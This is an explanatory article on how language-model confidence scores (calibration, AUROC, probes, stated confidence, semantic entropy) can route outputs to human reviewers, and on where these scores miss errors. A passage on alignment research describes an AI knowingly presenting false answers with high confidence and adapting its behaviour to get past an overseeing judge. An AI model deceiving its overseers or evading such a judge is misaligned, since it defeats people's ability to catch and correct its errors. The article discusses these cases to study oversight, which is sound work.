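# Calibrated model uncertainty as a way to target human oversight

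## What targeted oversight asks of a model's confidence

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system produces and correct or stop the system when it goes wrong. In targeted oversight, they check only part of the output, selected using a confidence score for each answer. If the scores are lower for wrong answers, an organisation can send low-scoring answers to people, accept the rest unread, and remove many of the errors with a fraction of the labour. Much current work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, whose wrong answers often read as smoothly as their right ones.

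People cannot check everything an AI system produces. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economic model of work that AI performs and people verify, divides a fixed human checking capacity by the number of items times the effort per item. For example, a hypothetical team with 40 hours a day that needs six minutes per item can check 400 items, or one in ten if the AI system produces 4,000. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this shortage will not hold back deployment, because the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of verifying it, which gives firms a reason to release unverified output. In practice, the alternative to targeted review is therefore more often spot checks or no review than full review. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) also treats the budget for human validation as fixed, and develops an algorithm that learns how to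 allocate it when nobody knows beforehand how reliable the AI is on each task. Confidence scores could provide a shortcut by estimating the reliability of each answer before anyone has looked at it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whether a model's confidence score can be used to target human oversight depends on which of two properties it has, calibration or discrimination. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute values.

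Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on failures of calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which credits the measure to Naeini and colleagues (2015), sorts predictions by confidence into M bins of equal width, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

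Here n is the number of answers and |B_m| is the number in bin m. Suppose 800 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 760 of them are right (0.95), while another 200 have a confidence of 0.6 and 140 are right (0.70). ECE is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. ECE has defects, such as noise in bins with few answers.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

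Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every answer has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is only 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, so its confidence scores can't help a reviewer choose which answers to read. A model can also discriminate well and be poorly calibrated. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) gives an example with two answers, a wrong one with confidence 0.9 and a right one with confidence 0.99. The ranking is perfect, but the scores are far too high. This hardly matters to a reviewer deciding what to read first, because the wrong answer still has the lower confidence and comes up first.

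*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains how a useless score can be perfectly calibrated. Calibration always holds relative to some way of grouping cases. The weakest form, marginal calibration, treats all cases as one group, so a constant score equal to the average accuracy satisfies it. The strongest, ideal calibration, requires the score to equal the true probability for each individual case. There are many forms between these, so a reviewer who is told only that a model "is calibrated" does not know which form it has reached.

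*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) shows the difference on real output. The researchers compared several confidence scores for a small language model, with two billion parameters, that answered 81% of 10,705 questions correctly. One was a confidence that the model wrote down with each answer. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state after the answer and was trained on answers already marked right or wrong. The self-reported score had a much better ECE than the probe (0.07 against 0.22), but its AUROC was barely above chance (0.57 against 0.88). The researchers then looked for a cut-off above which 95% of answers would be right. They could accept 62% of all answers using the probe and none using the self-reported score.

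The probe's poor calibration was also easy to repair. A standard rescaling, which changes the scores but not their order, reduced its ECE to 0.006. The evidence comes from a single small model and almost entirely from reading-comprehension questions, so the figures may not carry over to larger models. But this kind of rescaling can repair poor calibration and not a bad ranking in any model, because that follows from the mathematics.

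AUROC can also make a score look better than it is. In a simulation, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a score that depends only on how hard the question is, not on the answer, and it did well on both calibration and discrimination. The paper calls such a score uninformative in practice. That seems too strong for targeting oversight, since a review queue full of hard questions is better than a random one. The criticism is fair when someone must choose between several answers to the same question.

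### What review adds to accuracy

A model abstains when it gives no answer, and defers when it passes the decision to a person. The cases it passes on form the deferred set. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. In the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, the probe at its 95% cut-off had a coverage of 62% and a selective risk of 5%. The deferred set was the remaining 38% of answers, and 43% of these were wrong, compared with 19% of the whole workload.

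A concentrated queue is worth having only if people do something useful with it. On the cases the model keeps, its answer stands with or without reviewers, so those cases drop out of any comparison between the model alone and the model with review. What is left is an identity:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} = \text{share sent to people} \times (\text{reviewers' accuracy} - \text{model's accuracy on those cases})$$

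Reviewers' accuracy here means the accuracy of the decisions that come out of review, measured on the same deferred cases as the model's accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, used people's ratings on 280 of 1,918 items, or 14.6%. On those items, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, a gap of 10.8 points. Multiplying that gap by the share of items gives a gain of 1.6 points, which matches the measured rise in overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

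An invented example shows how much the choice of cases to review matters. A model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. People have time to review 100. They correct 70% of the wrong answers they see and wrongly change 10% of the right ones.

| Cases people review | Errors among them | Errors they correct | Right answers they spoil | Errors left in the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
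| 100 at random | 10 | 7 | 9 | 102 |
| 100 least confident | 60 | 42 | 4 | 62 |

Reviewing 100 answers at random slightly lowers overall accuracy. The model got 90 of them right and the reviewers finish with 88, so accuracy changes by 0.1 × (88% − 90%) = −0.2 points. Of the 100 least confident answers, the model got only 40 right and the reviewers finish with 78, so accuracy rises by 0.1 × (78% − 40%) = 3.8 points. The constant score from the earlier example would do no better than random review, despite its perfect calibration, because the review queue is a random draw when every score is equal.

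The reviewers' own accuracy fell from 88% to 78% when the queue improved, although they were the same people with the same skill. A manager who judged the review desk by its accuracy alone would conclude that targeting had made the desk worse.

These reviewers correct 70% of errors but damage 10% of right answers, so review fixes more answers than it damages only if errors make up more than one-eighth of the queue. A random sample from a model that is wrong 10% of the time falls just short of that threshold. Random samples from better models fall further short, so targeting matters more for a good model than for a poor one.

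Even a perfect ranking, which would put all 100 errors in the queue, would still leave 30. Of the 62 errors that remain in the table, 40 never reached a reviewer, reviewers missed 18, and they introduced the other 4.

### Four conditions

The claim that confidence can target oversight therefore needs four things to be true together:

1. The score is lower on errors.
2. The cut-off fits the attention available.
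3. Reviewers beat the model on the cases they receive.
4. The errors that matter are ones the model doubts, that is, ones with low scores.

There is direct evidence that the gain from targeting depends on how well the confidence score picks out errors. *System Switch* (2026) had fast decision models pass some of their cases to a slower reasoning model, and compared passing on the least confident cases with passing on random ones. Across nine models, each tested with the answer options in two orders, the rank correlation between a model's AUROC and its advantage over random deferral was 0.87. The 18 results are not independent, and because the cases went to another model, they are evidence about which cases to pass on but not about human reviewers. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) used human reviewers. It trained a separate predictor of whether they would confirm a model's output on business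 transactions, and sent them the 20% with the lowest estimated chance of confirmation. Of these, 92.5% needed correcting. That is a high share, but it means that at least 18.5% of all the transactions needed correcting, and errors are easier to find when they are common.

For a given confidence score, the cut-off determines both the accuracy of accepted answers and the number sent to reviewers, so an organisation cannot choose the two independently. When Alves and Vermeersch tested their probe on six question sets not used in its training, even the most favourable cut-off for 95% accuracy left 79% of answers for people, up from 38%. An organisation that had hired enough reviewers for 38% would have had to let the queue grow, hurry the reviewers or accept more errors.

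For the comparison between reviewer and model, Nalisnick and colleagues give the rule that minimises errors when all errors cost the same. Defer a case when the probability that the person is right exceeds the probability of the model's most likely answer:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{human right} \mid x) > \max_{y} \mathbb{P}(y \mid x)$$

Here x is what the system can observe about the case and y ranges over the possible answers. The model's confidence supplies only the right-hand side. A case where the model is 55% confident should stay with the model if the reviewer would be right 50% of the time, and a case at 90% should go to a reviewer who would be right 97% of the time. They also prove that whatever makes this choice must be calibrated finely enough to identify where each party is better, and that this is impossible when the person relies on information the system cannot observe, such as what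 a doctor has learned from knowing a patient for years. The invented example avoided this difficulty by assuming that reviewers correct 70% of errors in either queue. If people also find the model's low-confidence errors hard to correct, the real gain is smaller.

The identity treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are, and a confident error escapes human review however much damage it does. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audited models that return a choice and a probability instead of text. At confidence 0.97 or higher, one of them made 6 errors in 819 answers in Portuguese. That error rate, 0.7%, is below the 3% that a score of 0.97 implies, so nothing is wrong with the calibration. All six errors would still have gone unreviewed, and whether that is acceptable depends on what they were about.

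### Why alignment researchers connect self-assessment with oversight

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Two of its subproblems are honest self-assessment, which means getting a system to report accurately how likely it is to be right, and oversight, which means getting reliable judgements of output that is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. Progress on self-assessment could help with oversight, because if a system's reported confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong, reviewers can use it to decide which outputs to check first. A training method that widens this difference would help the same number of reviewers find more errors.

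Google DeepMind's safety plan for highly capable AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses the term amplified oversight for methods that aim at a judgement as good as one from a person who understood all the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. The methods rely on AI help, for instance two copies of a model that point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Even if the methods succeed, Shah and colleagues expect them to take too many resources to apply to every action. They therefore put a less resource-intensive AI judge in front, which handles most cases and escalates the unclear ones. They ask for well-calibrated uncertainty in this judge so that it seeks guidance when it needs to.

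This design uses the judge's confidence. The system under oversight does not flag its own doubtful cases, which departs from the simple claim. Calibration alone is not enough. A judge that assigned every action the average failure rate would be marginally calibrated but would never single out a case to escalate. The purpose Shah and colleagues describe also requires the judge to discriminate between actions that are more and less likely to fail.

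Shah and colleagues' definitions give a good reason to look beyond a system's own confidence. They distinguish mistakes, where an AI causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against the developer's intent. Their example of misalignment is an AI that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although it knows they are incorrect. A low confidence score can expose a mistake but is a poor detector of this kind of misalignment, because a system that presents an answer it knows to be false as true has no reason to give that answer a low score. A separate judge avoids that weakness, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the system may recognise that it is being judged and adapt its behaviour to get past the judge.

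## Getting a confidence score out of a language model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A confidence score for a single answer can come from three sources: the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, the confidence it states when asked, and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while answering, which a probe can read. Another method is to compare several answers to the same question, but this multiplies the compute needed.

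Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, credit Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with separating whether an answer the model has already given is right from whether the model knows the answer before it gives one. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better for less common questions. Part of that disagreement may come from how researchers read the token probabilities.

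### Token probabilities

At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For a multiple-choice question, the confidence score is the probability of the option the model chose. A free-form answer usually has several tokens, so their probabilities have to be reduced to one score. This can be the geometric mean, which stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long, or the lowest probability of any token. Yang and colleagues tested how well several scores predicted whether a small model, Qwen3-4B, could solve maths problems. The lowest token probability in a single answer gave a macro F1 of 0.76 (a measure of classification quality that weights both classes equally, where 1 is perfect). Two methods that compared five answers gave 0.75 and 0.78.

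*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's output probabilities are the only confidence signal that exists without anyone having to ask for it or interpret the model's behaviour. But companies that sell access to a model do not always provide these probabilities.

Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five small open models questions from four datasets, asking for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then held each answer fixed and measured its token probability in different contexts. After the prompt that had produced the answers, the average score was 0.73 and the AUROC 0.757. After the bare question, the same answers had an average score of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.568. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout,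 so it did worse than token probability in the first context and much better in the second. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. An organisation that uses token probabilities should therefore save them when the model writes the answer, rather than recompute them later from a shorter prompt.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, so their uncertainty is spread over the working. The probability of the final answer token is then often close to 1, whether or not the working was sound. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared this probability with the model's stated confidence on seven combinations of reasoning model and question set, and stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four.

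### Stated confidence

To get a stated confidence score, an evaluator gives the model the question, the model's answer and a request to rate the chance that the answer is right. The model replies with a number or a phrase from a fixed scale, such as "likely" for 60% to 70%. Stated confidence requires only the ability to send the model text, and for many widely used models it is the only score an outsider can get.

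The confidence a language model states is often far too high. In an audit of several models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same answers. Some replies contained no confidence score that a program could extract.

Stated scores can also bunch together. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, for a number from 0 to 100 on a set of hard multiple-choice questions, more than 98% of its replies were 100. No cut-off on scores like these gives a useful review queue. Kim and Kang tested whether the stated number depends on the answer by replacing the model's answer with others and letting it write only the probability. The probabilities barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

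### Probes

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, records its activations at one layer and one position in the text, and marks each answer right or wrong. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest kind. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, w. The score for a new question is the distance its activations h lie along that direction:

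$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The result is a ranking score, and it becomes a probability only after rescaling.

One study trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the model's activations at the end of the question, before it had written anything. About 160 trivia questions were enough to train a usable probe. On questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, the probe also predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, it stayed near chance no matter how many trivia questions were used for training.

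A probe that reads only the question gives the same score to every possible answer. It can be used to send questions elsewhere before the model answers them, but it cannot flag an occasional wrong answer to an easy question. Its score may also partly reflect simple features of the task. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, but prompt length alone reached 0.66, so the probe should be compared with 0.66 rather than with the chance level of 0.5.

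Long reasoning makes the signal harder to read here too. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting. A linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.64, while a small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.76.

The main practical obstacle is access, because only the developer or someone with a copy of the model can read its activations. Each new model also needs its own probe and set of marked answers.

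### Recalibration after training

Any of these scores can be consistently too high or too low, and a user can correct that without changing the model. Recalibration uses a set of answers already marked right or wrong to learn a function from raw scores to better-calibrated ones. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the logits by a single number τ before softmax, with τ chosen so that confidence on the marked set matches accuracy as closely as possible. Logits of 3, 0, 0 and 0 for four options give the first option a probability of 0.87. With τ = 2, they become 1.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.60.

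Isotonic regression needs only the scores, so it also works on stated confidence. It replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score, on the condition that a higher score never maps to a lower value. Where the data break that condition, it merges neighbouring groups and gives them their joint accuracy. Here is an invented set of 400 marked answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | After isotonic regression |
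|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The model was right more often when its confidence was 0.7 than when it was 0.8, so the method merges those groups. On these 400 answers, ECE falls from 0.175 to zero, but AUROC rises only from 0.60 to 0.61. A reviewer with time to read 100 answers still can't use the scores to choose among the 200 that now score 0.55.

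Temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence when a question has more than two options, but the fitting is not designed to improve that ranking. A second question with logits of 6, 4.5, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.81 before scaling, below the first question's 0.87, and 0.64 after scaling, above the first question's 0.60. The order reverses because the second question has one strong rival option and the first has three weak ones, and a higher τ gives weak rivals more weight.

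### Stated confidence against token probabilities

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared the two scores on 1,000 four-option factual questions and used another 1,000 questions for recalibration. Each of four models chose an option, then in a separate step saw its own answer again and picked one of ten confidence phrases.

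| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, stated, after isotonic regression | ECE, token | ECE, token, after temperature scaling | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

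The comparison that favours token probabilities is between raw stated confidence, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27, and rescaled token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.03 to 0.11. Before rescaling, token probabilities were worse calibrated than stated confidence in three of the four models, and after isotonic regression, stated confidence was better calibrated in all four. The difference in ECE therefore mostly reflects which score was recalibrated.

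AUROC is the more useful comparison for oversight, and token probabilities score 0.10 to 0.20 higher than stated confidence in every model. Stated confidence has an AUROC of about 0.55, so it orders a review queue only slightly better than chance. A probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations just before the answer reached 0.59, no better than the model's token probabilities, so a probe is not always worth the extra access to activations it requires.

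### What stated confidence tracks

The same four models then received the questions again with the option to abstain. Stated confidence and token probability from the first round each helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after accounting for the other. Stated confidence therefore carries information about the model's behaviour that token probabilities lack.

Kumaran's later study tested whether that information concerns correctness. Eight models answered questions, rated their confidence, and then chose whether to commit the answer to a fictitious user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. Token probabilities showed no such gap.

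The gap alone proves little, as Kumaran acknowledges. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level, its confidence will predict abstention better than correctness even if it is only an estimate of correctness. For the four models that do not reason at length, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of token probabilities that stated confidence could account for, the remainder still predicted correctness (median AUROC 0.69). This test relies on token probabilities capturing most of the evidence about correctness that the two scores share, which the data support for these models but not for reasoning models.

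An experiment by Kumaran and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B supports the same conclusion. They added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the model's activations. From the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence extreme, abstention fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, but accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Raising or lowering confidence mostly changed how often the model answered.

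In every combination of model and question set in Kumaran's main tests, models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. Suppose a model is wrong 30% of the time, and abstains on 35% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Errors then make up 43% of the answers it withholds, so reviewers who read those find more errors than they would in a random sample of the same size. But 65% of the errors still reach the user. Abstaining can also leave many questions unanswered. In the earlier experiment, under a prompt that urged caution, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Abstention is related to whether an answer is wrong, but too loosely to be the only filter.

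A model's stated confidence can fail completely as a guide to correctness when a question invites a particular mistake. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each one to the writer's age and gender and to state their confidence. The question invited a mistake because the youngest writer had the most formal style. Stated confidence rose with correctness only for Claude Fable 5, and weakly (r = +0.12). The correlation was about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o (−0.14 to −0.27). For the last three, sending the least confident answers to human reviewers would have caught fewer errors than choosing answers at random.

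The study used only three texts on one topic, in a set designed to mislead, so it cannot show how often this happens. The correlations also look more certain than they are, because they treat repeated judgements of the same three texts as independent. The study is better evidence that current models can be most confident when a surface cue is misleading.

Lee's figures also show the risk of applying one confidence cut-off to several models whose output goes to the same reviewers. When the texts came without background, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67, and DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average of 88. A shared cut-off of 80 would have sent most of Claude Fable 5's answers to reviewers and let most of DeepSeek V4's through. Recalibrating each model separately would correct that.

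## Semantic entropy and agreement between repeated answers

A language model that has learned a fact usually gives the same answer each time it is asked. A model that makes an answer up tends to give different ones, because it draws each token at random from its probabilities and no single answer dominates them. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a confidence score based on this difference. In one example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Hallucination is the general term for false or unsupported output, and Farquhar and colleagues call hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary in this way "confabulations".

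### Computing semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's repeated answers spread over different meanings. For one question, the procedure has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers at a temperature of 1. Temperature is the same divisor τ as in temperature scaling, applied here while the model writes. At 1 the model draws from its own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the likeliest token.
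2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other in the context of the question. A language model judges this, comparing each new answer with the first member of every existing group.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group. The simplest estimate is the group's share of the ten answers. If token probabilities are available, add up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead and rescale the totals to sum to 1.
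4. Compute the entropy over the groups, and flag the question if it exceeds a cut-off:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a model says six times out of ten that a museum opened in 1911, three times that it opened in 1912 and once that it opened in 1921. The groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Semantic entropy is in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm. Ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0, and ten that all differ in meaning have the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30.

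Entropy over wordings would be misleading here. If the ten answers about the museum all use different words, they count as ten groups of one and the entropy is 2.30. Ten differently worded statements that Paris is the capital of France also have an entropy of 2.30, although they all give the same answer. Grouping by meaning lowers the entropy to 0.90 for the museum answers and 0 for the Paris answers.

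The grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, so the procedure put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Semantic entropy is a score for the question, so the answers 1911 and 1921 both get 0.90. Self-consistency, a related method from Wang and colleagues (2023), takes the most common answer. The share of samples that agree with it can serve as a confidence score, which is 0.6 in the museum example. That share would still be 0.6 if the other four answers all differed from one another, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

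### The original tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school maths. Six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered in full sentences, giving 30 combinations of model and question set. The researchers measured how well semantic entropy predicted whether a model's low-temperature answer was wrong. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over token sequences without grouping by meaning, and 0.687 for a probe trained on marked answers. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when it is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether the main one is true. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different set.

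Long answers need an extra step because they can vary in ways that don't show whether the facts are right. A model asked twice for the same biography may describe the person's family first one time and the career first the next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average entropy over the six questions identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true. P(True) did slightly better than entropy only after the least certain 20% of claims were removed.

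Farquhar and colleagues present semantic entropy as progress on part of scalable oversight, because it detects errors that people might find plausible. They say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception, when the model misleads users in pursuit of a reward, or when its reasoning fails systematically.

They argue that confabulations were still a main source of error, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that can in principle detect other kinds of error too. That argument depends on the test conditions. They withheld the passages that normally come with some of the questions to make confabulation more likely, and the models they tested are now several generations old. Later work is a better guide to how many errors the method misses.

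### Costs and variants

The method needs ten extra answers per question and between 9 and 45 pairwise comparisons, each in both directions, depending on how many groups form. Checking the biographies took 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 in all, to look for 45 errors. The extra compute does not always clearly improve the score, as Yang and colleagues' maths test showed.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, applies the same idea to an answer one sentence at a time. It samples further answers to the same prompt and measures how well they support each sentence of the original. It needs only the text, so it works on models whose probabilities are unavailable. The number of comparisons grows with both the length of the answer and the number of samples, so checking an answer of 20 sentences against ten samples takes 200 comparisons.

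*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested a detector modelled on SelfCheckGPT on a set of subtle errors by ChatGPT. When the cut-off was set to catch about 95% of the false answers, the detector also flagged every correct one. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the answers directly, caught 67% of the false answers and flagged 7% of the correct ones. This is weak evidence about SelfCheckGPT itself, because the test used an imitation of the method and concerned answers about supplied documents.

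Semantic entropy probes (Kossen and colleagues, 2025) avoid sampling at the time of use. They are trained to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations, using entropy values computed for a set of training questions. A probe can then score a new question from one pass through the model, and training it doesn't require answers marked right or wrong. But an error that the model repeats every time has low entropy in the training data, so even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would rate that error as safe.

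### Errors that repeat

If all ten answers are wrong in the same way, they form one group with p = 1, and the entropy is 0, the same as for ten matching correct answers. *DECK* (2026) calls these consistent errors "entrenched", and *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls them "stubborn".

Consistent hallucinations are common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, sampled repeated answers on seven tasks using models that included GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4. Among the questions on which a model hallucinated, the share whose answers all fell into a single group ranged from 39%, on questions chosen for their ambiguity, to 99%, on summaries of financial texts.

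The 99% figure probably overstates how often the model repeated exactly the same error. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings, numerical representations of a text's meaning, were similar enough, rather than testing entailment. Two summaries that differ in one figure can be close enough to share a group, and these financial texts were full of similar names and figures. A version of the score that used the degree of similarity, without forming groups, raised the AUROC on the summaries from 0.49 to 0.75 with GPT-5.4. With GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC stayed near chance, at 0.47, so better measurement detects some of these errors in some models.

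The share also depends on the model. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) took three answers per question from four small models on three sets of factual questions. In three of the models, 59% to 77% of hallucinated questions produced a dominant wrong answer, compared with 16% to 30% in the fourth, Dream. Among 347 questions that both Dream and another model, LLaDA, got wrong, LLaDA repeated its error on 248 and Dream on 84, so the difference does not come from the questions. Darshan and colleagues counted a question as hallucinated only if all three answers were wrong, which excludes cases like the Sotorasib question. Including questions that a model sometimes answers correctly would lower the share of consistent errors.

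Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder these errors are to detect. They called an error consistent if all 15 samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5 had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. They then tested separately how well several scores distinguished right answers from consistent errors and from inconsistent ones. The ranges below cover four models on two question sets.

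| Score | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, because a consistent error scores about zero and no right answer can score lower. Darshan and colleagues found the same circularity in their own comparison, where a disagreement score had an AUROC 0.35 to 0.46 lower on repeated errors than on varied ones. When they kept the two classes of error fixed and switched to scores that do not use the groups of answers, such as word overlap between whole responses, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but still appeared in all 12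 combinations of model and question set.

The other rows of Tan and colleagues' table are more informative, because the definition of consistent errors doesn't force token probabilities or probes to do badly. Every score did worse on consistent errors, but the probes kept much of their value. They were trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect, so this result does not carry over to semantic entropy probes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) goes further than these results support in arguing that measuring uncertainty cannot address persistent errors and that they may need better training data or outside fact-checking. Outside checks are the more reliable remedy, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.8 can still put many consistent errors near the front of a review queue.

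Repeated sampling misses errors that a model makes consistently, and larger models do not solve this problem. Tan and colleagues counted errors in Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply with size, while consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. As a family of models improves, consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of those that remain.

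### How far token probabilities recover them

A model can give the same answer ten times and still assign only modest probability to some of the answer's tokens. Pawar and colleagues used this to build a score from the token probabilities in the same samples. The score adds the average entropy among the few most likely tokens at each position to the variance across samples in average token log-probability.

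For single-group questions, where semantic entropy is always zero, hallucinations had a higher median token score than right answers on six of the seven tasks. But 21% to 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the task, scored below the median right answer. With an uninformative score, 50% would fall there, so the token score ranges from clearly helpful to no better than chance.

The table gives AUROC for GPT-4.1-mini on all questions, including those whose answers all formed a single group. The classifier in the last column combines token features with semantic entropy and is trained on marked answers to the same task.

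| Task | Semantic entropy | Token score | Classifier using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Financial summaries | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

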